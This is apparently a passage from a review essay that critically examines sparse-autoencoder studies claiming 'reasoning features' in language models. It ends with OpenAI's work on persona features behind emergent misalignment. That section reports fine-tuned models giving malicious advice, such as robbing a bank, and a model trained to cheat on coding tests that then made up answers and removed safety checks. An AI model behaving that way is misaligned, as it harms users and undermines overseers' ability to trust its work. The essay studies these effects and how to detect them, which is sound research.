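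Galichin and colleagues did the reading themselves. They report no blinding, no ordinary features mixed in for comparison and no measure of agreement between readers. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, scored their sample of features blind.

### The circle in the selection

By construction, a feature with a high ReasonScore is active near most of the listed words. A reader who opens its strongest examples in the same collection will find those words, and "wait" or "perhaps" naturally suggests the label "reflection" or "uncertainty". The selection therefore nearly guarantees that the feature meets the first two criteria. This is a form of double dipping, but held-out traces wouldn't fix it, because the same words would appear there too.

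The researchers did apply some standard in their reading, since they rejected 154 of the 200 features, many for ambiguous activations. The third criterion is also partly independent of the word list, because ReasonScore doesn't use a feature's effect on the output. But the window includes the two tokens before each listed word, where the model is about to write it. A feature that only helps predict "wait" would be active there and would promote "wait", and a reader could easily count that as an effect on reasoning.

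To show that a feature represents reasoning, researchers need results they would not get from a feature that represents only the words. The steering experiments and the comparison with the base model might provide such results.

### Steering and its descriptions

Galichin and colleagues first steered each of the 46 features at strengths from −4 to 4 times its maximum activation and asked GPT-4o to describe how the outputs changed. The descriptions fell into groups such as self-correction, numerical accuracy and exploring several methods, with only five features under "Other Behavior".

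This evidence comes from the model's behaviour, so it depends less on the word list than the reading did. But some of the groups, such as "Semantic Elaboration", describe writing style as much as reasoning. Steering features from outside the list equally hard, and having GPT-4o describe the effects, would show whether it reports reasoning-related changes regardless of which feature is steered.

The researchers then measured accuracy on the benchmarks AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems), MATH-500 (500 easier ones) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). They added each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation, a strength they had chosen by testing ten features on MATH-500.

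On a first pass over MATH-500, most of the 46 features didn't help. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or cost up to 2 points, and the other eight cost up to 4. The researchers took the nine best, plus feature 3942, which shortened the traces at almost no cost in accuracy, and tested these ten on all three benchmarks. For each problem they took the majority answer from four responses. Their table lists seven of the ten:

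| Feature | AIME 2024, solved out of 30 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Change in trace length (AIME, MATH, GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 16 | 93.2% | 50.0% | |
| 3942 | 17 | 93.0% | 46.5% | −10%, −13%, −15% |
| 4395 | 17 | 95.4% | 52.0% | +19%, +5%, +8% |
| 16441 | 18 | 95.0% | 54.0% | +13%, +5%, +5% |
| 16778 | 17 | 94.0% | 51.0% | +14%, +21%, +14% |
| 25953 | 18 | 94.2% | 53.0% | +3%, +8%, +3% |
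| 46691 | 17 | 94.2% | 54.0% | +13%, +8%, +1% |
| 61104 | 20 | 95.0% | 53.0% | −3%, −8%, −5% |

Taken at face value, this is a good result. Six features improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, including one in science, even though the researchers had chosen them for accuracy in maths.

### How much the accuracy gains show

The MATH-500 column is circular because six of the seven features in the table were chosen for doing well on MATH-500, and their gains were then measured on the same 500 problems. Generating new responses to them would remove some of the luck from the first pass, but a feature that happens to suit these particular problems would keep its advantage.

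Chance could also produce roughly the result of the first pass, in which nine of 46 features gained half a percentage point or more. If repeated runs typically put a steered score about one percentage point above or below the unsteered one, about 14 of 46 features with no real effect would gain that much.

AIME and GPQA were not used in the selection, so their results are better evidence. The largest gain came from steering with feature 61104, which raised the AIME score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or from 16 correct answers to 20. Even if steering corrected four wrong answers and introduced no new errors, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.125, and this feature was the best of at least seven. On GPQA, the model answered 107 questions correctly with the best features, eight more than without steering.

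Every feature in the table did better than the unsteered model on AIME. The seven gains together are less convincing than they look, because they are all measured against the same unsteered result. If that result was low by chance, all seven features would look good.

The unsteered model's scores differ between versions of the study. Paper Reviews by AI's *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), an automatically generated summary, reproduces a table from the first version, which measured the accuracy of single responses and tested four other features. In that table, the unsteered model scored 46.6% on AIME and 54.0% on GPQA. The GPQA score equals the best steered result in the later version, even though the later version used a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single response. Steering with three of the four features in the earlier table lowered accuracy on GPQA.

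Even a reliable gain in accuracy wouldn't show that a feature represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work that raised accuracy on AIME-style problems just by replacing the model's end-of-thinking marker with "wait". A feature that made the model write "wait" more often might raise accuracy too.

### Longer traces

The abstract of *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* says that amplifying the features improves performance by 2.2% while making traces 20.5% longer. Both figures come from MATH-500, but from different features. Amplifying feature 4395 improved performance by 2.2 points and lengthened traces by about 5%, while amplifying feature 16778 improved performance by 0.8 points and lengthened traces by 20.5%.

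The same is true of AIME, where the four-problem gain came from a feature that slightly shortened the traces. Steering feature 4395 lengthened them most, and the model solved one extra problem. It also solved one extra with feature 3942, though the traces were 10% shorter than normal. Galichin and colleagues write that seven of the ten features improved both accuracy and depth of reasoning, but only five of those in the table raised accuracy and lengthened traces on every benchmark. *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models* (Khamadeev and Galichin, 2025), a summary from the researchers' institute, also presents longer reasoning and better accuracy as results of the same steering, but the table doesn't support a simple link between the two.

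Output length is a weak sign of reasoning. In the study's opening example, the model converts a point to polar coordinates in about 1,500 tokens. With steering, it uses about 2,000, lists the checks it has made and gives the same answer.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), traces also got longer when researchers suppressed the feature the study treats as central to reasoning, and the density of words about the model's own thinking increased. Suppressing another reasoning feature reduced that density. According to the paper, such changes show a departure from the model's stable state and shouldn't count as improvements.

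Adding random noise to a model's activations can have a similar effect. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did this to the same DeepSeek model and found that it wrote "wait" noticeably more often, in text that was still coherent. A direction they had derived for backtracking, in which the model abandons its current approach for another, had a much larger effect. The choice of direction therefore matters, but researchers need to compare a feature's effect with that of noise before they credit the feature with extra hesitation.

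### Comparison with the base model

If the features are specific to reasoning, they should appear only after reasoning training. To test this, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary web text. They then continued its training on the reasoning model's activations, on reasoning data, or on both in turn. They counted a feature as present if the direction of any feature in the new SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original feature's direction.

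| Activations used to train the SAE | Top 200 features present | 46 hand-picked features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, ordinary text | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning data | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning data (data changed first) | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning data (model changed first) | 73% | 51% |

The study's strongest evidence that doesn't depend on the word list is a comparison with the base model. The base model was given the same kind of traces, full of "wait" and "maybe", but its SAE had only 4% of the hand-picked features. If these features simply detected those words, most of them would probably appear in its SAE too.

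The result could still have a less interesting explanation. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces taught the model to write in their style, so it would also create or change features that help predict where "wait" comes next. Such features would be new and specific to the reasoning model without representing reasoning.

The threshold is another weakness because, as the researchers acknowledge, it may miss a feature whose direction has rotated during training. Even with the reasoning model and reasoning data, 40% or more of the hand-picked features failed to reappear, which the researchers attribute to continuing an SAE's training instead of starting again. Counting how many ordinary features, such as those for place names or punctuation, also fail to reappear would show how many disappear between the two models for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

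Ward and colleagues give a reason to think the base model does have something of the kind. They ran both models on the same traces and computed a direction for each by subtracting its overall average activation from its average activation shortly before the reasoning model had backtracked. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and the base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

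The base model's direction didn't directly promote words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract. It was also active across much of the text, so it wasn't a good detector of backtracking. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposed an existing representation. That fits the table above only if "absent" means that the SAE found no closely matching feature, not that the base model lacks the information. Khamadeev and Galichin's claim that the features emerge only in models trained for reasoning is stronger than the comparison supports.

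### An outside test of ReasonScore

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, tested whether ReasonScore finds features that can control how a model reasons. They trained new SAEs on the last layer of the same DeepSeek model and of another reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. They tested five reasoning strategies, including backtracking, planning and checking an answer by another method. They counted a feature as successful if language models judged that steering with it made the model adopt a strategy.

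| Selection method | Successful features, DeepSeek model | Successful features, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonScore | 33% | 27% |
| Promotes the strategy's keywords in the output | 61% | 52% |

About a third of the features chosen by ReasonScore therefore had a relevant effect, which is a fair yield for an automatic search. The comparison somewhat favours the output-based method, because its features are in the last layer and act on the next token almost directly, while Galichin and colleagues used features from layer 19.

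Fang and colleagues also ran a control that bears on the circularity, comparing steering with simply raising the scores of the strategy's keywords. On AIME problems, averaged over both models, steering produced the intended strategy in 76% of cases, and boosting the keywords did so in 41%. In one example, boosting made the model write "another" but keep testing values as before, whereas steering led it to try a different approach.

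The researchers then tried to correct wrong answers by inserting "wait" and letting the model continue. On MATH-500, the DeepSeek model corrected 21% of its errors with the word alone, and 33% when the researchers also steered it using a strategy that a trained program chose for each problem.

So some SAE features do more than promote words, even when a keyword search led to them. But Fang and colleagues selected their features by a different method and tested their effect on strategy before using them, so the result doesn't extend to the 46 features. The direct test for those 46 is to separate the words from the reasoning. Ma and colleagues did this by inserting words and rewriting texts, and some of the features they tested came from Galichin and colleagues' own SAE.

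## Testing reasoning features with inserted words and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues tested candidate reasoning features in six language models. They first inserted words typical of reasoning into ordinary text, then had a language model search for counterexamples for the features that hadn't responded to those words. None of the features that went through both tests met the study's criteria for representing reasoning.

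### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma and colleagues count logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberate planning as reasoning, among other processes. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

1. Reasoning specificity: the feature fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, across many subjects, and much less on other text.
2. Non-spurious correlation: it doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
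3. Semantic invariance: its activation stays roughly the same when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, tone or style but keeps the logic.

They call this definition intentionally strict. Useful features for much simpler patterns would fail equally strict criteria. For example, the feature for words beginning with S misses "short" because of absorption.

### The candidates

The study covers 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combine seven choices of model and layer with two collections of reasoning traces. One collection, s1K-1.1, contains solutions to 1,000 hard maths problems, and the other, General Inquiry, contains about 6,000 answers on many subjects. Six more configurations use three other models, and the last two repeat one of the main configurations with different ways of ranking features. The non-reasoning texts come from the Pile, a large public collection of English text.

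For each configuration, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 ordinary ones. They kept features with a Cohen's d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a significant difference after correction for multiple testing, then took the 100 with the highest d. The mean d of these candidates ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main configurations.

Most candidates were already doubtful on the first criterion because many were weak detectors. When Ma and colleagues repeated one configuration with features ranked by AUC, the top 100 had a mean AUC of 0.667, so a random reasoning text activated a typical candidate more strongly than a random ordinary text only about two times in three. Which features ranked highest also depended heavily on the choice of reasoning texts. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for maths were also in the top 100 for General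 Inquiry.

The researchers also cut every text to at most 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. They describe this in an appendix as truncation, which would leave mainly the openings of the traces, where a model tends to restate the question and announce a plan. So features for backtracking would have had little chance of being selected.

### Why a sparsity penalty can favour cues

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up cues. Suppose the activations on reasoning text have two parts. One is a stable cue, such as the direction for a word that appears in most traces. The other varies from one piece of reasoning to the next and is spread thinly over many directions. A single feature can represent the cue and remove a large error. Representing the varied part takes many features, each of which removes too little error to offset its sparsity penalty. The SAE therefore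 keeps the cue and discards most of the rest.

To put this in symbols, let c be the direction of the cue and v₁ to vₙ the directions of the varied part, all perpendicular and of length 1. The activation vector is

x = a·c + b(g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ)

Here a is the strength of the cue, and each gᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The varied part then has an average squared length of b², however many directions it has. The SAE already has these n + 1 directions, and chooses activations z₀ (for the cue) and z₁ to zₙ that minimise

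‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₀| + |z₁| + … + |zₙ|)

Because the directions are perpendicular, each activation has its own solution. The SAE moves the true value towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps an activation of a − λ/2 for any n. The values in the varied part have a typical size of b/√n, so as n grows, nearly all of them fall below λ/2 and disappear. The theorem limits what remains:

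average of (z₁² + … + zₙ²) ≤ b² · 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If the penalty λ is half the signal scale b, then u = √n/4. The table gives the bound as a fraction of b², along with the exact value, which can be calculated from a formula in the proof.

| Dimensions of variation (n) | Upper bound on the fraction recovered | Exact fraction |
|---|---|---|
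| 4 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

A cue of strength b would keep 0.56 of its squared length in every row. The bound is loose, so the real effect is stronger than the theorem implies. With four dimensions, the bound gives no information, because the fraction can't exceed 1.

A second theorem covers TopK SAEs, which keep the K largest activations. It limits the recovered fraction to

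(K/n)(2 ln(2n) + 2)

With K = 10, this is at most 0.17 for 1,000 dimensions, but for 100 dimensions the bound is again above 1.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every piece of reasoning uses all n directions a little. If each text instead used just one of 100 directions, at strength b, that direction would keep 0.56 of its squared length, the same fraction as the cue. SAEs are designed for activations of this second kind, and the theorem doesn't show which kind reasoning produces.

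The mathematics also doesn't require the cue to be a word. If a language model had one stable direction for "a deduction is under way", the same theorem would predict that an SAE keeps it. The analysis also leaves out how an SAE learns its directions, how those directions overlap, and how a real encoder computes all its activations in a single pass. Ma and colleagues call their analysis stylized and say that it doesn't fully describe training. It gives a plausible reason for SAEs to favor cues, but evidence about actual features has to come from the experiments.

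### Inserting words into ordinary text

The first experiment tests the second criterion. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the single tokens, pairs and triples on which it had the highest mean activation in the reasoning texts. They then measured the feature's activation on 500 ordinary texts, with and without some of these tokens inserted.

They tried eight ways of inserting tokens. In four, they added three single tokens, for example at the start of the text, scattered through it or in place of existing words. In the others, they inserted pairs or triples of tokens, or a token together with one that often precedes it. They calculated Cohen's d between the altered and unaltered texts for each method and kept the largest value. The table gives totals for the main configurations.

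| Largest effect of insertion | Threshold | Maths candidates | General Inquiry candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | d of at least 0.8 | 348 | 266 |
| Medium | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 75 | 92 |
| Small | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 122 | 133 |
| Negligible | d below 0.2, or not significant | 155 | 209 |

Each column covers seven sets of 100 features. The share of candidates that responded at least slightly ranged from 45% to 90% across the sets. In the study's first version, from January 2026, the range was 59% to 94%. The features that didn't respond are called context-dependent.

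Inserting three words into a 64-token text doesn't turn it into reasoning, but it raised the activations of the 614 features with large effects by at least 0.8 standard deviations. That is about as large as the difference between reasoning and ordinary text used to select the candidates. This is convincing evidence against labeling these 614 as reasoning features.

### Small effects and the best of eight methods

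The headline range is less impressive than it looks because it includes small effects. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random altered text activates the feature more than a random unaltered one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A good reasoning feature could respond that much to "therefore" and still meet the first criterion, which requires only that it fire much less on ordinary text. Counting only medium and large effects lowers the range to between 29% and 75%.

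Taking the best of eight methods also makes it easier for a feature to count as responding, though rarely by chance. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so a feature with no real response would reach 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time. But a feature that responds to only one method gets the same label as one that responds to all eight.

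The study also compares the altered texts only with unaltered ones. In one configuration, adding three words at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of the features, but any three misplaced words might disturb the activations somewhat. Inserting unrelated words in the same places would show how much of each effect comes from the feature's own words.

Results for the older Gemma 2 models, which are in an appendix, were much weaker. Between 43% and 56% of candidates responded at all, and at most 8% had a large effect. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these features rely less on shallow cues, but add that this doesn't make them reasoning features. They write in their summary that most candidates are highly sensitive to a few inserted tokens, but this doesn't hold for Gemma 2.

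In a separate analysis of one Gemma 3 configuration, Ma and colleagues report that inserting words raised activations to the level of real reasoning text. The means support this, at 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion closed only about a third of the median gap between ordinary and reasoning text. A few features with very large activations probably dominate the means.

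The test can also miss simple triggers. The 30 most activating tokens accounted for over half of the total activation for 71% of the General Inquiry candidates, compared with 42% of the maths candidates. Although the General Inquiry candidates generally depended on fewer tokens, they responded to insertion slightly less often. One likely reason is that General Inquiry contains many stock phrases, such as "First, I need to". A feature for this phrase might fire only on the word "I", but inserting "I" alone won't activate it, and the full phrase is longer than anything the researchers inserted. A feature that appears context-dependent may therefore just detect a slightly longer phrase.

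### Counterexamples written by a language model

For the context-dependent features, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, search for counterexamples. Each round had three steps:

1. Gemini received the feature's strongest tokens and phrases, along with some reasoning texts that activated it, and proposed what the feature responds to.
2. It wrote five texts without reasoning that fit the proposal, and five paraphrases of the feature's strongest reasoning examples that kept the meaning but changed the wording.
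3. The researchers ran these texts through the model and the SAE. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

The search ended when it had three valid counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the evidence to classify the feature.

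In the January version, Gemini wrote new reasoning texts instead of paraphrases. Switching to paraphrases improves the test because each one starts from a text on which the feature fired strongly. If the feature doesn't fire on the paraphrase, the change in wording is the most likely cause.

The main configurations had 364 context-dependent features. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 per configuration, 248 altogether. Gemini classified none as genuine reasoning features, and classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. A further 126 features from the other eight configurations gave the same result. Some features may appear in more than one configuration, so the number of distinct features could be smaller.

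Feature 4010, from a middle-to-late layer of the smaller Gemma 3 model, almost certainly responds to the phrase "First, I need to". It fires strongly on a solution that begins with the phrase and then adds 2 marbles to Olivia's original 7. It fires just as strongly on a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table" and describes crumbs from dinner. But it barely fires on a paraphrase of the marble solution that begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and reaches the same answer of 9.

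### How hard the search is to pass

A useful but imperfect detector could fail this search. Gemini can write 50 texts of each kind over ten rounds, and a feature fails if it gets at least three of each kind wrong. Suppose a feature gives the right answer on 90% of such texts, independently of one another. It would have about an 89% chance of getting at least three texts of a given kind wrong, and a 79% chance of doing so for both kinds. Gemini also adapts its texts based on earlier rounds, which makes the feature more likely to fail.

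The speed of the search suggests that most of these features were much worse than that. Three quarters of the features in the study's count needed no more than two rounds, or ten texts of each kind. A feature that is right 90% of the time would fail that quickly in only about 0.5% of cases. To produce the observed speed, features would have to fail on roughly four texts in ten. (The appendix with these figures covers 153 features, not 248, and doesn't explain the difference.)

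Some of the supposed failures are debatable, however. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, but characters plan in at least two of the texts "without reasoning". In one, a prisoner needs to hide from the guards, get to a ventilation shaft and open its grate with a small knife. In another, someone works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. One paraphrase, by contrast, contains little reasoning for a feature to detect, because it is a single general statement about how background information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries.

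Gemini proposed the explanations, wrote the texts and classified the features. Ma and colleagues don't report having people judge whether the texts contained reasoning. A blind check like the one Tian and colleagues ran on generated texts would settle many of these cases. The text about crumbs on the table would surely pass such a check, but the one about the prisoner might not.

### How often features survive any paraphrase

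Features for many kinds of patterns can stop activating when the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. Common features, which were active on at least half of the activation vectors, stayed active on a paraphrase at least 96% of the time. Rare features, which were active on 0.5% to 5% of the vectors, stayed active only 59% to 65% of the time.

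These paraphrases weren't designed to deactivate any particular feature. A rare feature that stops activating on 35% to 41% of paraphrases would almost certainly do so at least three times in 50 attempts, whatever it represents.

When a paraphrase turns off a feature, it is often because a TopK SAE keeps only the most active features. A small change in wording can push a feature just below the cutoff even though most of the evidence for it remains. Huang and colleagues found that features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time and those farthest above it 0.6% of the time. Ma and colleagues paraphrased each feature's strongest examples, which probably lie well above any cutoff, so this effect is unlikely to explain most of their false negatives. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, SAEs and paraphrases.

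Ma and colleagues didn't include a positive control. They put no feature known to be good through either test, so there is no direct evidence that a good feature could pass. One candidate is the code-error feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which fired on bugs in three programming languages but not on a typo in English. Researchers could search for correct programs that activate such a feature and for rewritten bugs that don't. They could also test a probe trained on reasoning in many styles. If these controls failed as quickly as the reasoning candidates did, the failures would be better evidence about the search than about whether the candidates track reasoning.

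### Steering three features

Ma and colleagues also steered the three features with the highest d in one configuration of the larger Gemma 3 model. They added each feature's direction at twice the feature's maximum activation and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond.

| Feature | AIME 2024, solved out of 30 | GPQA Diamond, correct out of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 8 | 75 |
| 1053 | 6 | 27 |
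| 0 | 3 | 40 |
| 578 | 8 | 66 |

The paper describes the effects as minimal changes or degradations, and the January abstract called the degradations slight. That description fits feature 578, but not a fall from 75 correct answers to 27. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give about 50 correct answers. A score of 27 suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, and that the push was probably too strong.

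The experiment therefore shows little about whether weaker steering with these features would help. It also doesn't test the accuracy gains that Galichin and colleagues reported for features chosen by ReasonScore, because those gains came from the DeepSeek model. Ma and colleagues present the steering only as a supplement to their other tests.

Ma and colleagues ran their insertion test and counterexample search on the DeepSeek model, using Galichin and colleagues' SAE. Of the top 100 candidates, 77 responded to inserted words with the maths traces and 59 with General Inquiry, and Ma and colleagues classified all 40 of the context-dependent features they examined as confounds. But they ranked the features by d instead of ReasonScore, so these candidates might not include any of the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected by hand.

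### Limits of the negative result

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast. Their study doesn't rule out that a feature responds partly to a phrase and partly to the reasoning, that a model spreads its reasoning over many features, or that it represents reasoning in a way no single direction captures.

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* offers some evidence for mixed features. When the researchers suppressed features associated with a model's thinking mode, the model also used much less mathematical notation and almost stopped putting its final answers in the requested box. They conclude that the same features support both reasoning and formatting. They may be right, but the suppression also made some output repetitive, and a badly disrupted model would probably lose its formatting anyway.

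The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* distinguishes the steering studies from the work of Ma and colleagues. Steering shows whether a feature can change how a model reasons, while inserted words and paraphrases test what the feature's activation means.

The survey also points out that a control should preserve whatever is claimed to be constant. A feature for a word wouldn't be expected to activate on a paraphrase that removes the word. So the paraphrases are evidence against the label "reasoning", but a narrower label, such as "announces a plan in the first person", could still be correct.

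A narrower target would also make the positive claim easier to test. The survey cites a study of language models that learn from rewards given in the prompt. Researchers linked features in these models to specific quantities in a known learning algorithm. Such a quantity has a definite value at each step, which leaves much less room to argue about whether a text contains it.

### Backtracking without its usual words

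A later study, *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), used similar controls to compare several kinds of SAE. It proposed SAEs that encode the average activation over a passage instead of the activation at each token. The researchers expected this to favour meaning over individual words. They trained every SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features each.

The researchers looked for features that matched five kinds of reasoning, including planning, backtracking and induction. A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind. The researchers used 400 to choose one feature per SAE and kept 100 for testing. Before making the control texts, they fixed the feature and its threshold, which they set to allow false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary documents. A language model then rewrote each test passage in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the usual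 cue words, and the other kept the cue words but removed the reasoning.

This test avoids one problem with the search by Ma and colleagues. It uses a fixed set of texts for each feature, so the result is a success rate instead of a pass-or-fail judgment after repeated attempts to make the feature fail.

On 100 texts with backtracking but no cue words, the feature from the best passage-level SAE fired on 66%, while the features from two token-level SAEs fired on less than 5%. With this sample size, the 66% is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 75%. The token-level result agrees with the finding of Ma and colleagues, who used a different model and chose features differently.

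Wang and colleagues also averaged two rates over all five kinds of reasoning: how often a feature fired on reasoning without the cues, and how often it stayed off on cues without the reasoning. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9% on these controls, below the 50% that a feature would score by never firing. Three versions of a passage-level SAE scored between 59% and 64%, which is above that baseline but far from reliable.

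The comparison put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the researchers built the controls around the words that most activated those SAEs' features. They removed these words from one set of texts and inserted them into the other, but did nothing equivalent for the passage-level features. Those features may respond to other cues, such as words about obstacles and changed plans, which the rewriting left in place. The results also depended on how activations were pooled. When the researchers pooled one token-level SAE's activations over passages and reset the threshold, the share of original texts its backtracking feature missed rose by 31 percentage points, but the share of cue-only texts it correctly ignored rose by 24 points.

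The passage-level result is still the closest thing to a positive control for such tests, since it shows that an SAE feature can keep firing on most rewritten examples of backtracking. Researchers could check whether the feature tracks backtracking by applying the counterexample search to it, using cue words from the passages that activate it most strongly and having people judge the texts blind.

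## Misaligned persona features selected by contrast and tested by intervention

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed features in the company's GPT-4o model and checked how its answers differed. Most of the tests on reasoning features, by contrast, changed the text and checked whether the feature still fired.

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. After fine-tuning on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o recommended robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

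### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of about 6,000 examples. Some sets contained correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong advice in one of eight fields, such as health or law, and others contained secure or insecure code. The researchers also trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They then searched for features in four steps:

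1. They ran the models on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they subtracted its mean activation before fine-tuning from its mean activation afterwards. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation vector, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
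3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, used the highest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten features most.

The table lists the ten features. For the last column, the researchers repeated the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data to see whether they could have found the features without prompts that bring out the misalignment.

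| Label | Rank by increase on the 44 prompts | Rank by increase on fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
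| First-person narrative | 573 | Below 1,000 |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest steering effect, but nine features had larger increases in activation, and none of those nine were in the final ten. Ranking by activation increase alone would have picked the wrong features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on four open models and found no correlation between a feature's rank and its steering effect.

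Vetter and colleagues also improved the contrast by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so features that merely respond to medical or legal language largely cancel out.

### How the answers were graded

GPT-4o graded the answers using a written rubric. It first set aside refusals and answers that were incoherent, off-topic or obviously satirical, and the researchers generated replacements for these. It scored the rest from 1 to 5 for how evil they were, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

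For every model they called misaligned, Wang and colleagues read a sample of the high-scoring answers and confirmed that most deserved their scores. This checks the grader's precision but not its recall, because they don't report reading any low-scoring answers. They also don't give the sample sizes or a measure of agreement between readers.

Under the rubric, the grader must not treat a harmful answer as satire, even if the model seems to be joking. This is sensible for a safety test, but the score therefore doesn't distinguish malice from playing a malicious character for comedy. The distinction matters here because most of the ten features have labels related to sarcasm or fiction.

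### Effects on behaviour and use as a detector

Steering with the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The first effect is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the feature from 1,000 candidates by its effect on the same 44 prompts. They appear to have based that choice only on steering with the feature, so the reduction in misalignment from steering against it is closer to an independent test.

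In the open model Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice made at most 35% misaligned. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions.) But features that caused misalignment didn't always reverse it. The strongest ones in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B failed to realign models across all three fields of bad advice.

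As a detector, the toxic persona feature separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly among those that Wang and colleagues examined. Some of this was built in, since they had ranked the features by their increase in nine of the same misaligned models. Models that played no part in the ranking are more informative:

- When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature's activation already rose substantially, though the model's misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.
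- The activation also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% too. On other tests, that model was more likely to give made-up answers and to remove safety checks.
- It hardly rose in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, some of which had moderate to high misalignment scores.

If the feature's activation rises in a model that scores 0% on misalignment, the rise could be an early warning or a false alarm. The cheating model supports the first reading, because it behaved worse in other ways. The feature seems to miss misalignment in the models trained on human answers, but those models were also often incoherent, and less than 1% misalignment remained once the researchers excluded incoherent models. Wang and colleagues think this misalignment is a different effect. If so, the feature detects one kind of misalignment, and a low activation doesn't show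 that a model is safe.

The researchers say their case was relatively easy. They already knew which misbehaviour to look for, and a grader could recognise it. The fine-tuning was also brief, so misalignment was likely to be one of the largest changes inside the model.

### What the name "toxic persona" adds

The steering results alone would justify a plainer label, such as "makes GPT-4o's answers more malicious". Calling the feature a "toxic persona" adds the claim that it represents a character with consistent traits. Wang and colleagues use this claim to explain emergent misalignment. In their account, the model learns many characters in its original training, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

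The paper offers five kinds of evidence for the name. In ordinary documents, the feature fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable people, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks and offensive passages. Among jailbreaks, it fires more strongly on those that give the model a new character. Steering with the feature produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. The feature also promotes tokens such as "killing", "attackers" and "executions".

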